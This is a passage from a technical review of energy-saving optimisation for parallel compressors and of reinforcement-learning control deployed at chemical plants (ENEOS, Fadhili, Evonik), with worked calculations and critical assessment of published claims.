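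Now let fouling raise the first machine's power by 20 per cent at every flow. With the old split, the station needs 48.0 MW. The worn machine's marginal power is 0.186 and the clean one's is 0.155, so flow should move to the clean machine until

1.2 × [0.155 + 0.001 (m₁ − 150)] = 0.155 + 0.001 (m₂ − 150)

With a total flow of 300 kg/s, this gives about 136 kg/s for the worn machine and 164 kg/s for the clean one. The station then needs about 47.7 MW, which is 0.22 MW (0.45 per cent) less than with the old split. The wear itself adds 4.4 MW, so the new split recovers only about a twentieth of that, and the operator would have to clean the machine to recover the rest.

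The new split also moves the worn machine closer to surge. If the station's target falls to 270 kg/s, the same calculation gives the worn machine 122 kg/s and saves 0.18 MW compared with an equal split. But if the anti-surge control line is at 128 kg/s, 10 per cent above the surge flow, the recycle valve opens. The machine then compresses 128 kg/s to deliver 122, which uses an extra 0.94 MW, about five times the saving. An optimiser that treats the control line as a limit keeps the worn machine at 128 kg/s and still saves 0.14 MW.

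Keeping the old split can also move a machine towards surge if the station sets equal speeds instead of equal flows. A fouled compressor usually produces less pressure at a given speed. Because it shares an outlet pipe with the clean machine, its flow drops until it can match the pressure there, which brings it closer to surge.

### How much a better split can save

Wear changes the best split when it multiplies the power curve, as in the example, or adds an amount that grows with flow. If the worn machine instead needed 2 MW more at every flow, its marginal power would stay the same, and so would the split. Zagorowska, Skourup and Thornhill (2020) work through several such cases in *Influence of compressor degradation on optimal operation of a compressor station*.

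They then calculated 90 days of operation for a station with three compressors, using industrial performance maps and demand data. One or two machines had 10 or 20 per cent wear. The best load split used up to 0.8 per cent less power than equal sharing, or about 1 MW less for a station using 120 MW. The saving almost disappeared on two days when demand was so high that all three machines were at their limits. Heavier wear could also reduce the saving, because the clean machine reached its maximum flow and the worn ones had to take the rest.

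These results come from a conventional optimiser with a known amount of wear, and nothing was run on a plant. Zagorowska and colleagues advise that any trial should show savings consistently larger than the error in predicted power. This is hard to show when the saving is below 1 per cent, because a 1 per cent error in that prediction could hide it.

The calculation assumes that wear does not change the flow limits. Zagorowska and colleagues cite earlier work in which wear moved the surge line to lower flows, so the old limit would be cautious.

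### Learning the performance maps

Wear is hard to measure directly, but operators can calculate a compressor's efficiency from its flow, pressures, temperature and power. In *Application of Gaussian Processes to online approximation of compressor maps for load-sharing*, Ahmed, Zagorowska and colleagues (2021) used such estimates to learn the map that gives efficiency for each flow and pressure ratio.

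Two designs were tested on a station with three unequal compressors, but only in simulation. One starts with a quadratic formula for each compressor's map and uses a Gaussian process to learn the formula's error. The other uses a Gaussian process to learn the whole map without an initial formula. The learned maps are updated regularly. Whenever the station's target changes, a conventional optimiser uses them to calculate a new split between the compressors and automatically sends it to the flow controllers.

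Ahmed and colleagues created plant-model mismatch by fitting the initial formulas to only 2, 5 or 20 points and then shifting them by random amounts. Over three simulated days, the Gaussian processes brought power use close to that of an optimiser with perfect maps after a few changes of target. The design without a formula improved faster than the one that started from the two-point formula, because it had no inaccurate formula to correct. Ahmed and colleagues plot these results but give no percentage saving.

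The learned maps were accurate only where the station had operated. Flow and pressure at a station tend to rise and fall together along one curve set by the pipes' resistance. The optimiser's solutions lie on that curve, so errors elsewhere do little harm until a change in the pipework moves the curve.

A bigger gap is that the simulated machines did not wear during the three days, so the program learned maps that were unknown but fixed. To keep its dataset small, it also discarded new measurements that resembled ones it already had. If a machine became dirty, this rule could keep the data from when it was clean and discard the new measurements that showed the change. That depends on whether the program compares efficiencies as well as flows and pressures. Either way, the program needs a way to remove old data.

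### Measuring slopes instead of maps

Modifier adaptation suits load sharing because the best split depends on marginal power, the slope of each compressor's power curve. In 2016, Milosavljevic, Cortinovis and colleagues tested the method on simulated stations with two and six compressors (*Optimal Load Sharing of Parallel Compressors via Modifier Adaptation*).

A station controller adjusts the torque of all the machines together to hold the total flow. The optimiser adds a separate correction to each machine's torque. Its model wrongly assumes that all the machines are identical, so without measurements it would always split the load equally.

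Each machine's flow and power depend only on its own torque, so Milosavljevic and colleagues can test all six machines at once. They raise half of the torques by 15 newton metres and lower the others by the same amount, which hardly changes the total flow. This method needs only two settled operating points for any number of machines, whereas changing six torques one at a time would take seven.

With measurement noise of 0.33 per cent, the scheme reached the best split in three or four rounds. Each flow target lasted less than half an hour, far less than many refinery units need to settle once.

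| Simulated station | Total flow, kg/s | Power saved compared with equal sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Two compressors | 200 | 1.6% |
| Two compressors | 150 | 1.1% |
| Six compressors | 600 | 1.3% |
| Six compressors | 490 | 0.8% |

The method learns corrections from the plant, not a policy. The test moves stop once power changes by less than 0.1 per cent between rounds and restart when the station's target changes. Slow wear might go unnoticed in between, but this should matter little at a station whose target changes several times a day.

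The 2016 study also assumes that every machine runs far from surge with its recycle valve closed. The group's later paper, *Real-time optimization of load sharing for gas compressors* (2020), extends the method to compressors in series and to operation close to surge, again in simulation. According to Milosavljevic's doctoral thesis (2018), operation near surge introduces discontinuities that complicate the slope estimates. In the two-machine example, cutting the clean machine's delivery by 1 kg/s saves about 0.13 MW just above the control line but almost nothing below it, because there the recycle valve makes up the missing flow. A test move that crosses the line would mix the two slopes and give an estimate that is wrong on both sides.

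### When the flow fluctuates

Even a perfect map can lead to a poor load split if the machines do not stay at their targets. Dong, Zagorowska and Mercangöz (2025), in *Optimizing Parallel Gas Compressor Operations Under Flow Disturbances*, simulated three compressors, one of which is very efficient up to a certain flow but quickly loses efficiency above it. A conventional optimiser loads this machine almost to that flow. When demand fluctuates, the pressure controller repeatedly moves the machine above that flow and back, which raises average power.

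Dong and colleagues calculated the average power at each target flow from 1,000 random disturbances with a standard deviation of 10 kg/s. They fitted a Gaussian process to these averages for each machine and used the fitted models to optimise the load split. The new splits moved load away from the sensitive machine earlier and used 4.3 per cent less energy than the conventional optimiser's. An MPC design that recalculated every 10 seconds instead of every 250 saved a further 2.2 per cent.

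Dong and colleagues chose the gas flows to highlight this sensitivity, and the conventional split was already robust at low loads. The 4.3 per cent saving is therefore not typical. The study also assumed that the maps were correct and did not change, so it addresses a different error from the one wear causes.

None of these load-sharing methods uses RL, and there is little reason to use it for a single split, as in Konow's steady-state problem. RL is likely to be more useful for pipeline-station decisions that affect the following hours or weeks: whether to start another machine, how much gas to pack into the pipeline before a peak in demand, or when to stop a dirty compressor for washing. A policy for those decisions could leave load sharing to a conventional optimiser and surge protection to the anti-surge controllers. It would still have to learn from a simulator whose machines wear, because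 if the simulated compressors never got dirty, for example, it could not learn when to wash them.

### A test on laboratory equipment

The studies by Ahmed, Milosavljevic, Dong and their colleagues ran entirely in simulation. *Minimum Energy Adaptive Load Sharing of Parallel Operated Compressors* (2022) reports tests on laboratory hardware as well as simulations. Its adaptive program used over 4 per cent less energy than equal load sharing, and over 2.5 per cent less than a common industrial scheme that keeps every machine equally far from surge.

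The second comparison is more useful, because a station that already uses the industrial scheme would gain only that much. The abstract does not separate the laboratory results from the simulated ones. A laboratory rig has real sensors, valves and delays, but it cannot reproduce months of fouling or the consequences of surge in a 20 MW machine.

### Learning limits from the safe side

All these optimisers learn or correct power use while taking the surge limits as known. If the limits themselves are uncertain, a program has to learn them without crossing them. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues published an algorithm for this in 2015, called SafeOpt. As Li and colleagues describe it, SafeOpt works like this:

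1. An engineer supplies at least one setting known to be safe.
2. Gaussian processes predict the performance and the margin to each limit at every possible setting, with an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate.
3. The program adds a setting to the safe set only if the pessimistic estimate meets every limit.
4. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that might be the best and settings whose measurement might enlarge the set. It tries the one with the most uncertain prediction.
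5. It adds the new measurements to its data and repeats the process.

For step 3, the original algorithm also uses a bound on how fast the margin can change from one setting to another. If l is the pessimistic margin at a safe setting, L is this bound and d is the distance to a new setting, the new one is safe when

l − L × d ≥ 0

Suppose a compressor runs at 140 kg/s and the program estimates its surge margin at between 14 and 26 kg/s. If the margin can shrink by at most 1.2 kg/s for each 1 kg/s cut in flow, the program may cut the flow by 14/1.2, or about 12 kg/s, to 128 kg/s. A measurement at that flow may allow a further cut.

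SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, which makes sense only if the machine stays the same. In Li and colleagues' version, TVSafeOpt, the safe set can shrink. The program receives a second bound, r, on how much any margin can change in one time step. It widens every old estimate by r at each step and tightens the test to

l − L × d − r ≥ 0

If r is 2 kg/s, the compressor may go no lower than 130 kg/s. After three steps without new information, the estimated range for the margin at 140 kg/s has widened to between 8 and 32, and the program may go no lower than 135 kg/s. After seven steps, the pessimistic margin is zero and 140 kg/s is no longer in the safe set. New measurements prevent this by narrowing the estimates again.

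The Gaussian processes also give old data less weight. In the compressor study, the correlation between the current flow margin and the margin at the same setting 80 steps earlier is 0.61. It falls to 0.14 at 160 steps and about 0.01 at 240.

### TVSafeOpt on three compressors

Li and colleagues first tested TVSafeOpt on an invented problem in which the safe region moves back and forth. The starting point became unsafe at times, and TVSafeOpt removed it from its set of safe settings while SafeOpt kept it. At the three moments the paper illustrates, every setting TVSafeOpt classified as safe was safe.

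The second test was a simulated station with three compressors of the same design. Demand, head and each machine's wear changed over time, following data from Zagorowska's doctoral thesis. The program could choose among 60 flows for each machine, or 216,000 combinations, and began by splitting the flow equally. It had to learn seven limits: a minimum and a maximum flow for each machine, and a minimum total delivery. Each machine's minimum flow was the higher of its surge limit and its flow at minimum speed.

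The comparison included SafeOpt and a conventional optimiser that used straight-line approximations of the flow limits.

| TVSafeOpt's result | Compared with SafeOpt | Compared with the approximate optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe settings in the safe set | 73.9% fewer | 97.6% fewer |
| Share of the truly safe region covered | 40.0% lower | 61.4% lower |
| Cumulative shortfall from the best performance | 74.9% higher | 208.1% higher |

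TVSafeOpt chose far fewer unsafe settings than the other methods, but its settings used considerably more power. Part of the difference may arise because the other methods could use settings that broke the limits, but Li and colleagues attribute it mainly to TVSafeOpt's conservative choice of settings while the problem kept changing.

TVSafeOpt still included some unsafe settings in the case study, though 73.9 per cent fewer than SafeOpt. The theorem guarantees, with high probability, a safe set that contains none, and Li and colleagues write in the abstract that the case study confirms that TVSafeOpt ensures safety. The likely explanation is that the compressor experiment appears to have used a version of the algorithm that the theorem does not cover. Li and colleagues give this version in the appendix because they found the bounds L and r hard to estimate in practice. It does not use those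 bounds and accepts any setting whose pessimistic prediction meets the limits.

The count covers settings that the program wrongly classified as safe, including ones it never tried, so it does not measure how often a machine would have surged.

The delivery limit was also looser than stated. The main text requires the station to meet full demand, but the formula in the appendix requires only 67 per cent of it. The looser limit was probably necessary because the algorithm must start from a point with some margin on every limit, and an equal split that exactly meets demand has no margin on delivery.

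### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the safe set meets every limit at all times. The engineer chooses δ, and the program calculates how wide its estimates must be. It multiplies the Gaussian process's standard deviation by

√β = B + σ √(2 (γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here σ describes the measurement noise, and γ is the most information the measurements so far could have provided. B bounds how irregular the true power and margin curves can be, given the kind of Gaussian process the engineer has chosen. The engineer has to set B without being able to measure it on the compressor. If it is too low, the estimated ranges are too narrow and the probability of 1 − δ no longer holds.

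The starting set is easier to provide, because a station that has run on equal sharing for years has a well-tested starting point, at least for present conditions. But if the safe set becomes empty, the algorithm stops while the station still has to deliver gas, so the engineer needs a fallback. The original starting point may not work as one, because it may no longer be safe.

The algorithm also needs a reading, which can be noisy, of each margin at every setting it tries. The simulation provided these directly, with noise equivalent to about 2 kg/s for the flow limits. A real station can measure total delivery, but no instrument measures the distance to surge. The control system calculates it from the measured flow and an assumed surge line, so if wear has moved the real line, the calculated distance is wrong by the same amount. Correcting that error would take a controlled surge test or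 some early sign of instability, such as pressure pulsations, because more data from safe operation would not reveal it.

The bound on change, r, is reasonable for fouling, which develops over days or months, but a sudden fault can exceed it. Suppose a broken part damages the impeller and cuts the true margin at 140 kg/s from 20 to 3 kg/s between two time steps. The program still classifies 130 kg/s as safe. If it moves the machine there, the machine goes into surge, and the first measurement that could reveal the fault arrives too late to prevent it. The anti-surge controller may not help either, because its control line was drawn for the undamaged machine.

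If the station survives that move, new data may contradict the program's old estimate. At 140 kg/s, the old estimate, widened by r, puts the margin between 12 and 28 kg/s, while new data might put it between −1 and 7 kg/s. TVSafeOpt combines estimates by keeping the range where they overlap, but these two don't overlap. The published algorithm checks for an empty safe set but not for this contradiction. A station using it would need a rule that treats such a conflict as a fault, discards the old data and returns control to a simpler scheme.

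Raising r to cover sudden faults does not work, because a bound of 17 kg/s per step would exceed the pessimistic margin of 14 in the example, and even the current setting would fail the test. Li and colleagues mention earlier methods that restart exploration from a backup policy when they detect a change, but warn that detection may be unreliable. Sudden faults need protection outside the optimiser, such as a surge detector that opens the recycle valve fully and vibration trips on each machine.

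### Moving the surge margin

Reducing recycling is another way to save energy. ABB, which supplies compressor controls, says in its *SmartSharing* slides that better load sharing can save 1 to 6 per cent of fuel or power and reduce recycling in normal operation. In one example from the slides, maximising compressor efficiency saves 2.1 per cent and minimising fuel gas directly saves 5.6 per cent. These are ABB's own estimates, and it says that the saving depends on the plant and suggests a study before any investment.

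Better load sharing reduces recycling by keeping machines away from the control line. An adaptive surge margin instead moves the line closer to surge when the program's estimate of where surge begins has little uncertainty. With a 10 per cent margin, a clean machine from the example that has to deliver only 110 kg/s must compress 128 kg/s and needs 18.6 MW. With a 5 per cent margin, it compresses 122 kg/s and needs 17.9 MW. The smaller margin saves 0.78 MW, about 4 per cent of the machine's power, but only while the machine is recycling.

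A flow meter that reads 5 per cent too high eliminates the smaller margin. The controller receives a reading of 122 kg/s when the true flow is 116.5, right at the surge point. With the larger margin, the same error would leave the true flow at 122 kg/s. Wear and changes in gas composition can also move the surge point.

Whether the saving justifies the risk depends on how often the machine recycles. Suppose, for illustration, that it recycles for a tenth of the year, electricity costs $50 a megawatt-hour, and a damaging surge costs $2 million in repairs and lost deliveries. The smaller margin then saves about $34,000 a year, and an increase of 1.7 percentage points in the annual probability of such a surge would cancel that saving. No learning method described here has been tested well enough to rule out an increase that small.

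An adaptive margin is easier to justify if the program can widen it automatically but needs an engineer's approval, and preferably a new surge test, to narrow it. Narrowing the margin by mistake can damage the compressor within seconds, while an unnecessarily wide margin wastes some power until someone corrects it.

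## ENEOS and Fadhili: reinforcement learning in control of working plants

Since 2022, an RL policy has operated two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, without a person approving each move. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, a control-system supplier, built the policy. In 2025 Yokogawa announced a second installation, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several policies work together.

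Both sites have a learned optimiser that acts on the plant automatically. Yokogawa trained the policies on simulators, but nothing published shows that either simulator takes in live measurements.

### Two valves that needed constant attention

The column separates butadiene from hydrocarbons that boil at similar temperatures. Its heat comes partly from steam and partly from waste heat from elsewhere in the plant. Waste heat saves steam, but the supply varies. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature also disturbs the column. If the liquid level fluctuates, the butadiene can become less pure.

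Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level and use as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura described the work at a 2026 Yokogawa conference, and Control Global reported his talk in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa.

Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* knew the DCS and advanced process control (usually MPC) well, but had tried and failed to automate the valves with them. According to the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, the plant already ran on PID control and multivariable MPC, and operators worked by hand only where disturbances were too strong.

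The policy took over this manual task. It sends valve positions directly, with no PID controller beneath it.

### How FKDPP learns

The algorithm is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP. Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, and it first appeared in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). A close variant followed in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020).

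Dynamic policy programming changes the policy gradually. Some RL methods switch straight to whichever action currently looks best, so one misleading run can reverse the policy. Here, each round of learning changes the probability of choosing an action according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × advantage)

The advantage is how much more total reward the program expects from that action than from its average choice in the same state. A small η keeps the changes small.

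Suppose the policy is equally likely to open or close a valve slightly, and opening appears better by 1 unit in a noisy run. With η = 0.5, exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so the probability of opening rises from 50 to 62 per cent. If closing appears better by 1 unit in the next run, the probability returns to 50 per cent.

Random errors therefore tend to cancel, and according to the 2020 paper, this part of the algorithm helps it learn stably from few samples. Errors that always point the same way add up, so if a faulty simulator overrates opening by 1 unit in every round, the probability of opening passes 99 per cent after ten rounds. Gradual learning therefore does not protect against the model exploitation that Quah and colleagues observed.

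The kernel is a formula that measures how similar two plant states are. A column with dozens of measurements never returns to exactly the same state, so the program estimates an action's value from what happened in similar states. Unlike a Gaussian process, a kernel-based policy does not automatically estimate its uncertainty. In a state very different from any in its training data, the policy still produces an action, but one based on little information.

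"Factorial" means that the program chooses each valve's move separately. With ten valves and five possible moves for each, this leaves 50 options to evaluate instead of almost 10 million combinations. However, the program may miss moves that work only in combination. With two valves, as at ENEOS, there are 10 options instead of 25 combinations, so this part of the algorithm matters much less there.

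The 2020 study tested its variant on a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures using Knowledge, Dynamic Simulation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) appears to use the same simulator. The simulator has eight sections, from the feed to the final separation, and 36 malfunction scenarios that include pump failures and heavy rain. The program had no process equations, but it learned a stable policy that increased production. In 2019, Yokogawa also tried FKDPP on a training rig with three water tanks.

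Yokogawa says that FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials. Koul (2022), in *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious*, traces this figure to experiments on a simulator. Each trial is presumably a full simulated run with many valve moves, so the figure is not comparable with Konow's 5,000 samples. It also leaves out the time spent tuning the algorithm's own settings. That tuning is much of the work of getting RL to function, according to *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, which tested a more cautious learning method on the simulated vinyl acetate process.

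The projects still take a long time, even though the learning is fast. The ENEOS project took 18 months, from August 2020 to February 2022. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan estimates that a typical deployment takes one to two years. In *Smart control, real impact* (2025), Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, call conventional advanced process control slow because it typically takes seven to eight months.

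### From the simulator to the valves

The engineers trained the policy on OmegaLand, a simulator from another Yokogawa subsidiary. Yokogawa (2022) said the plant model was generated from design information, but four years later Sakura said the team built it with actual plant data. The engineers may have done both, by fitting a design model to measurements. If they used design information alone, the policy learned on a simulated column with clean exchangers and unworn valves.

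Neither company has published its reward function. Gopalakrishnan says the general method is to reward the program for moving towards the desired outcome and penalise it increasingly as it moves away, so the penalty acts as a soft constraint.

Engineers then compared the policy's output with about a year of recorded plant data and with live readings. They checked whether its output was stable, what it would have done when problems occurred, and whether veteran operators agreed with it. If they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy saving, they returned the policy to training.

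Recorded data can show what the policy would have done, but not how the column would have responded. If the operators had a valve at 45 per cent and the policy would have chosen 50, the record contains only the level that resulted from 45. Finding out what happens at 50 requires a test on a simulator or the plant.

For the next six months, the policy ran in advisory mode. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At the old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, the policy would have made about 17,500 recommendations in that time, far more experience than most of the simulation studies provide.

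But operators carried out only the recommendations they accepted. If one in a thousand was bad and they rejected all of those, the plant would have run perfectly during the six months. In closed loop, at the same rate of recommendations, the policy would make a bad move about every ten days. The number of rejections is therefore the most useful result of this stage, and neither company has published it.

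The closed-loop run lasted 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa, success required at least 30 days entirely under the policy's control, and the run ended only because the plant was due for maintenance. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product.

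The operators were less relaxed than that record suggests. During the 35 days, operators called a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The run continued, so either the answer was no or the operators changed their minds. They asked permission even though they had a working stop function, in a trial that needed 30 uninterrupted days to succeed. A site copying this approach could tell operators beforehand that they may stop the policy without asking, and that a stop will not count as a failure.

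Closed-loop control resumed after the maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system after nearly a year, in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. In 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of routine use with no problems related to the model.

### The limits around the policy

Rule-based limits restrict what the policy can send to the valves. According to the government summary, the output must stay within a range that matches the equipment's safe operating specifications. This is a hard constraint on valve positions but not on the liquid level, so a series of permitted moves can still take the level out of range, as happened with temperatures on the simulated offshore platform.

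As a backup to these limits, the plant kept its existing alarms, interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold) and safety instrumentation. These depend on measurements, so a false level reading can cause several layers of protection to respond wrongly at once, as in the 2005 Texas City refinery accident.

Operators can also stop the policy and return to conventional DCS operation. On this column that means adjusting the valves by hand, because no conventional controller had worked. This fallback depends on the operators' skill. They used to make these adjustments almost 100 times a day, but after four years of automatic control, some may hardly have done it. Regular manual shifts would maintain the skill but use some extra steam.

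The government summary also describes a project by the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, in which the system had to indicate whether the plant was within the range of conditions the system had been trained on. The entry for Yokogawa and JSR lists no such indicator. If the installed policy lacks one, operators have to notice unfamiliar conditions themselves.

That entry also describes an advisory system, in which a person decides whether to use each value. Ten months after the entry was published, the policy was running in closed loop, without that decision. The published assessment therefore does not cover the change to closed loop. JSR evaluated the safety of the closed-loop trial and, with Yokogawa, prepared a response to AI malfunctions.

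The assessment followed the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021). According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's summary, *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition links AI assessment to established methods such as HAZOP, in which a team works through what could happen if each flow, level or temperature departed from its intended value. JSR's Masataka Masutani and Yokogawa's Keiichiro Kobuchi, who had served together on the committee that wrote the guidelines, knew the subject well, but the assessment was not an outside review.

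### Whether the policy keeps learning

Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the policy keeps learning after installation. Donepudi and colleagues describe FKDPP as constantly learning, but also write that the policy resumed work after a shutdown without retraining. Gopalakrishnan says that Yokogawa develops the models and trains the agents off site, then installs a small program that exchanges data with the DCS. The installed policy probably stays fixed until engineers replace it, though none of the sources is explicit about this.

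Engineers have replaced the control model at least once. Plant staff said in the interview that a more stable version started in April 2022, after Yokogawa had studied the first version's behaviour and data from the plant. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa nevertheless said that "the same AI control model" could stay in use after modifications to the plant, and presented this as a sign of robustness. Both accounts can be true if the old version still worked and the new one was better, but then the new version was running for most of the year of stable operation.

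The 35-day run ended less than ten weeks before the end of April. If the changes used data from that run, the new version cannot have gone through another six months of manual entry, though a small change may not need that long. A general rule for how much testing each new version needs would be useful to other plants, but neither company has published one.

At the time of the interview, the team was building another version, meant to hold the level within about 2 per cent of its target instead of 5. If it did not work, they would go back to the current version, which is a better fallback than manual control as long as the plant has not changed too much since that version was trained.

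There is no public information on whether anyone still updates the simulator. A fixed policy can cope with some changes in the plant because, like any feedback controller, it responds to measurements. At ENEOS, the policy coped with seasonal changes. Four years of routine use is encouraging evidence that it also copes with slow fouling over several years, though it may have been replaced during that time.

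Yokogawa's newer procedure replaces the engineered simulator with a neural network trained on two years of plant data. This saves modelling work, but where a policy is already in control, the last two years of data would contain mostly that policy's moves. A simulator fitted to them could learn little about the effects of other moves, including those a better policy would make. Big West Oil's engineers had the same problem because their setpoints had hardly changed. Keeping data from the years of manual control would help, though those data describe the plant as it was then.

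### What the saving of 40 per cent refers to

Yokogawa and ENEOS report that the policy cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control. A footnote to the 2023 announcement limits this figure to the steam previously used to hold the liquid level. Later accounts omit this limit, and Donepudi and colleagues apply the 40 per cent to the steam consumption of the whole column. The share of the column's steam used to hold the level is not public, but if it were a quarter, the saving for the column would be 10 per cent.

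The companies also give no steam figures in tonnes, no dates for the manual baseline and no correction for the supply of waste heat. If more waste heat was available in the year of the test, the plant would have needed less steam under either manual or automatic control. A simple trial that alternated weeks of manual and automatic control through one winter and one summer could separate the effect of the controller from that of the waste heat.

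Yokogawa lists the avoided cost of off-spec product among the benefits, a claim that needs similar care. Hasegawa writes that the column already made good product most of the time, with occasional brief upsets, and that output during the 35 days equalled that of average periods of normal operation. On this account, the policy matched the operators on quality while using less steam.

There is no known comparison with a well-tuned MPC. The plant's failed attempts at automation are some evidence that the problem is hard, since the site had the experience to make a serious attempt, but they don't show that every form of MPC would fail. The natural comparison would be with an MPC that uses a nonlinear model of the column, perhaps from the simulator used to train the policy.

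No log of overrides has come to light either. "No model-related problems" could include occasions when an operator stopped the policy because of a faulty sensor or an unusual feed. Even if nothing went wrong, 35 days without a serious failure is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of up to about 31 a year, assuming such failures occur at random at a constant rate. Four years without one lowers that limit to about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. This is good evidence that serious failures are not frequent, but it cannot show that they are as rare as a plant would want when one could cause a fire.

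Almost every account comes from Yokogawa, its employees or its customers. Named ENEOS managers have said publicly that the system runs every day, which would be hard to invent. The size of the saving is less certain because it depends on a calculation that no outsider has checked.

### The operators' case

At ENEOS, Sakura's team left alone the PID and MPC controllers that already worked and looked for a job that still took up operators' time, had useful data and offered a real gain. The alternative to the policy was therefore a person making two linked adjustments every 15 minutes, day and night, alongside other work. People get tired and distracted, and they differ in skill. One of the plant's staff said the policy can also operate both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do.

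The policy also controls the same two valves as the operators, within a restricted range, so any single position it can choose is one that an operator could already have chosen. The plant's alarms and interlocks already had to cope with operators setting either valve wrongly. The policy could still make mistakes more often than a person, or make different ones.

The column also leaves time to correct mistakes. Operators had adjusted it every quarter of an hour, so someone could normally notice the level drifting after a bad move and step in. A compressor approaching surge does not leave that time. The policy did not have to be perfect to be safe here, as long as people were watching and the protection worked. Sakura's summary is that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

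The gradual introduction gave the operators reasons to trust the policy and a chance to find faults before it acted alone. The nervous phone calls stopped, and staff now say they learn new ways of operating the column by watching the policy. ENEOS has kept the system for four years, although it could have switched it off at any time if it had found the policy unreliable or seen no benefit. The company is working on improvements and wants to use the system on a harder process downstream.

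This is a strong case for using a learned policy on a slow, already protected task that people had done by hand, but it depends on those features. Where a conventional controller already works, the policy has to outperform that controller rather than a tired operator. Where the process is fast, the operator's stop offers much less protection. Even Yokogawa's Hiroaki Kanokogi told Koul in 2022 that people remain very important for recovering from unexpected disturbances.

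### Several policies at Fadhili

At Fadhili, the policies control the removal of acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. In a typical unit, a solution of amine in water flows down a column against the rising gas and absorbs the acid gases. Steam heats the amine in a second column to drive them off, and pumps send the amine back to the first. Circulating less amine or using less steam saves energy but reduces how much acid gas the unit can absorb, so the treated gas moves closer to its limit for hydrogen sulphide, which is highly poisonous.

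Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents, each with its own policy, now control the unit directly. The company trained them on a simulator of the plant, evaluated them and connected them to the existing control system, which kept its safety functions. Aramco introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled its core process.

In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent and power use by about 5 per cent, the process was steadier, and operators intervened manually far less often. The announcement gives no baseline and no hydrogen sulphide readings. The figures cannot show whether the agents removed waste or used up a margin that operators had kept for difficult conditions. In October 2025 Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way, and no later results have been found.

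Neither company has published how many agents there are, what each controls or how they coordinate. Gopalakrishnan describes them in one place as complementing each other and in another as working independently. The difference matters because policies that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

Suppose one agent sets the amine flow and another sets the steam. The treated gas contains 2 parts per million (ppm) of hydrogen sulphide, against a limit of 4 ppm, and each agent proposes a cut that would add 1.5 ppm. Each cut passes when checked alone, because it would raise the level to 3.5 ppm, but together they would raise it to 5 ppm, even if their effects only add. A safe design has to check the combined move, let the agents act in turn and wait for the plant to respond, or give each agent a share of the margin. If each agent had 1 ppm, neither could make its full cut.

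Agents can also correct the same error twice. If hydrogen sulphide is 1 ppm above its target and two agents each make a full correction, it falls to 1 ppm below. Both then reverse their moves, and it returns to 1 ppm above. With three agents, the error doubles at every step. Training the agents together can teach each to make only part of the correction, but the right share depends on how strongly the plant responds to each agent, which the simulator may model inaccurately.

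Retraining also becomes harder. Each agent learns to control a plant that includes the other agents, so retraining one changes the conditions the rest learned to handle. Engineers would have to retest the whole group after changing one agent. If all the agents learned on one simulator, they would also share its errors.

The three phases reduce some of these risks. Engineers could watch a smaller group on the real plant before adding to it, so a problem that appeared after an addition would be easier to trace. They could also fall back to an earlier group that had already run on the plant.

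Stopping an agent is more complicated at Fadhili than at ENEOS. Three agents, for example, have eight possible combinations of on and off, so an operator who stops one may put the unit into a combination that nobody has tested. Aramco could avoid this with a rule that stopping one agent stops them all, but the operators would then have to take back every task at once, probably during the disturbance that made them press stop.

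## Evonik's dashboard and a refinery trial: people approving recommendations

Before the ENEOS policy began controlling its two valves, operators spent six months typing in the recommendations they accepted. Evonik Oxeno, the part of the German company Evonik that processes hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms (C4), has run a distillation column in a similar way since late 2024. Software recommends an efficient operating point, and an operator decides whether to use it. The column uses a lot of steam to separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of very similar molecules.

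### A million simulations behind a dashboard

The system, called COMPAS, uses surrogate models. According to Evonik, the team built a physical simulation of the process from measured material data, checked it against operating data, and ran it for more than one million operating scenarios. They then trained AI models on the results. These surrogate models find a good operating point in seconds, while the simulation can take hours.

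The team used simulated data because plant records cover only a fraction of the conditions a plant could face, as Big West Oil found. Simulation fills the gaps, but the surrogate also learns the simulator's errors, and training on more runs doesn't remove them.

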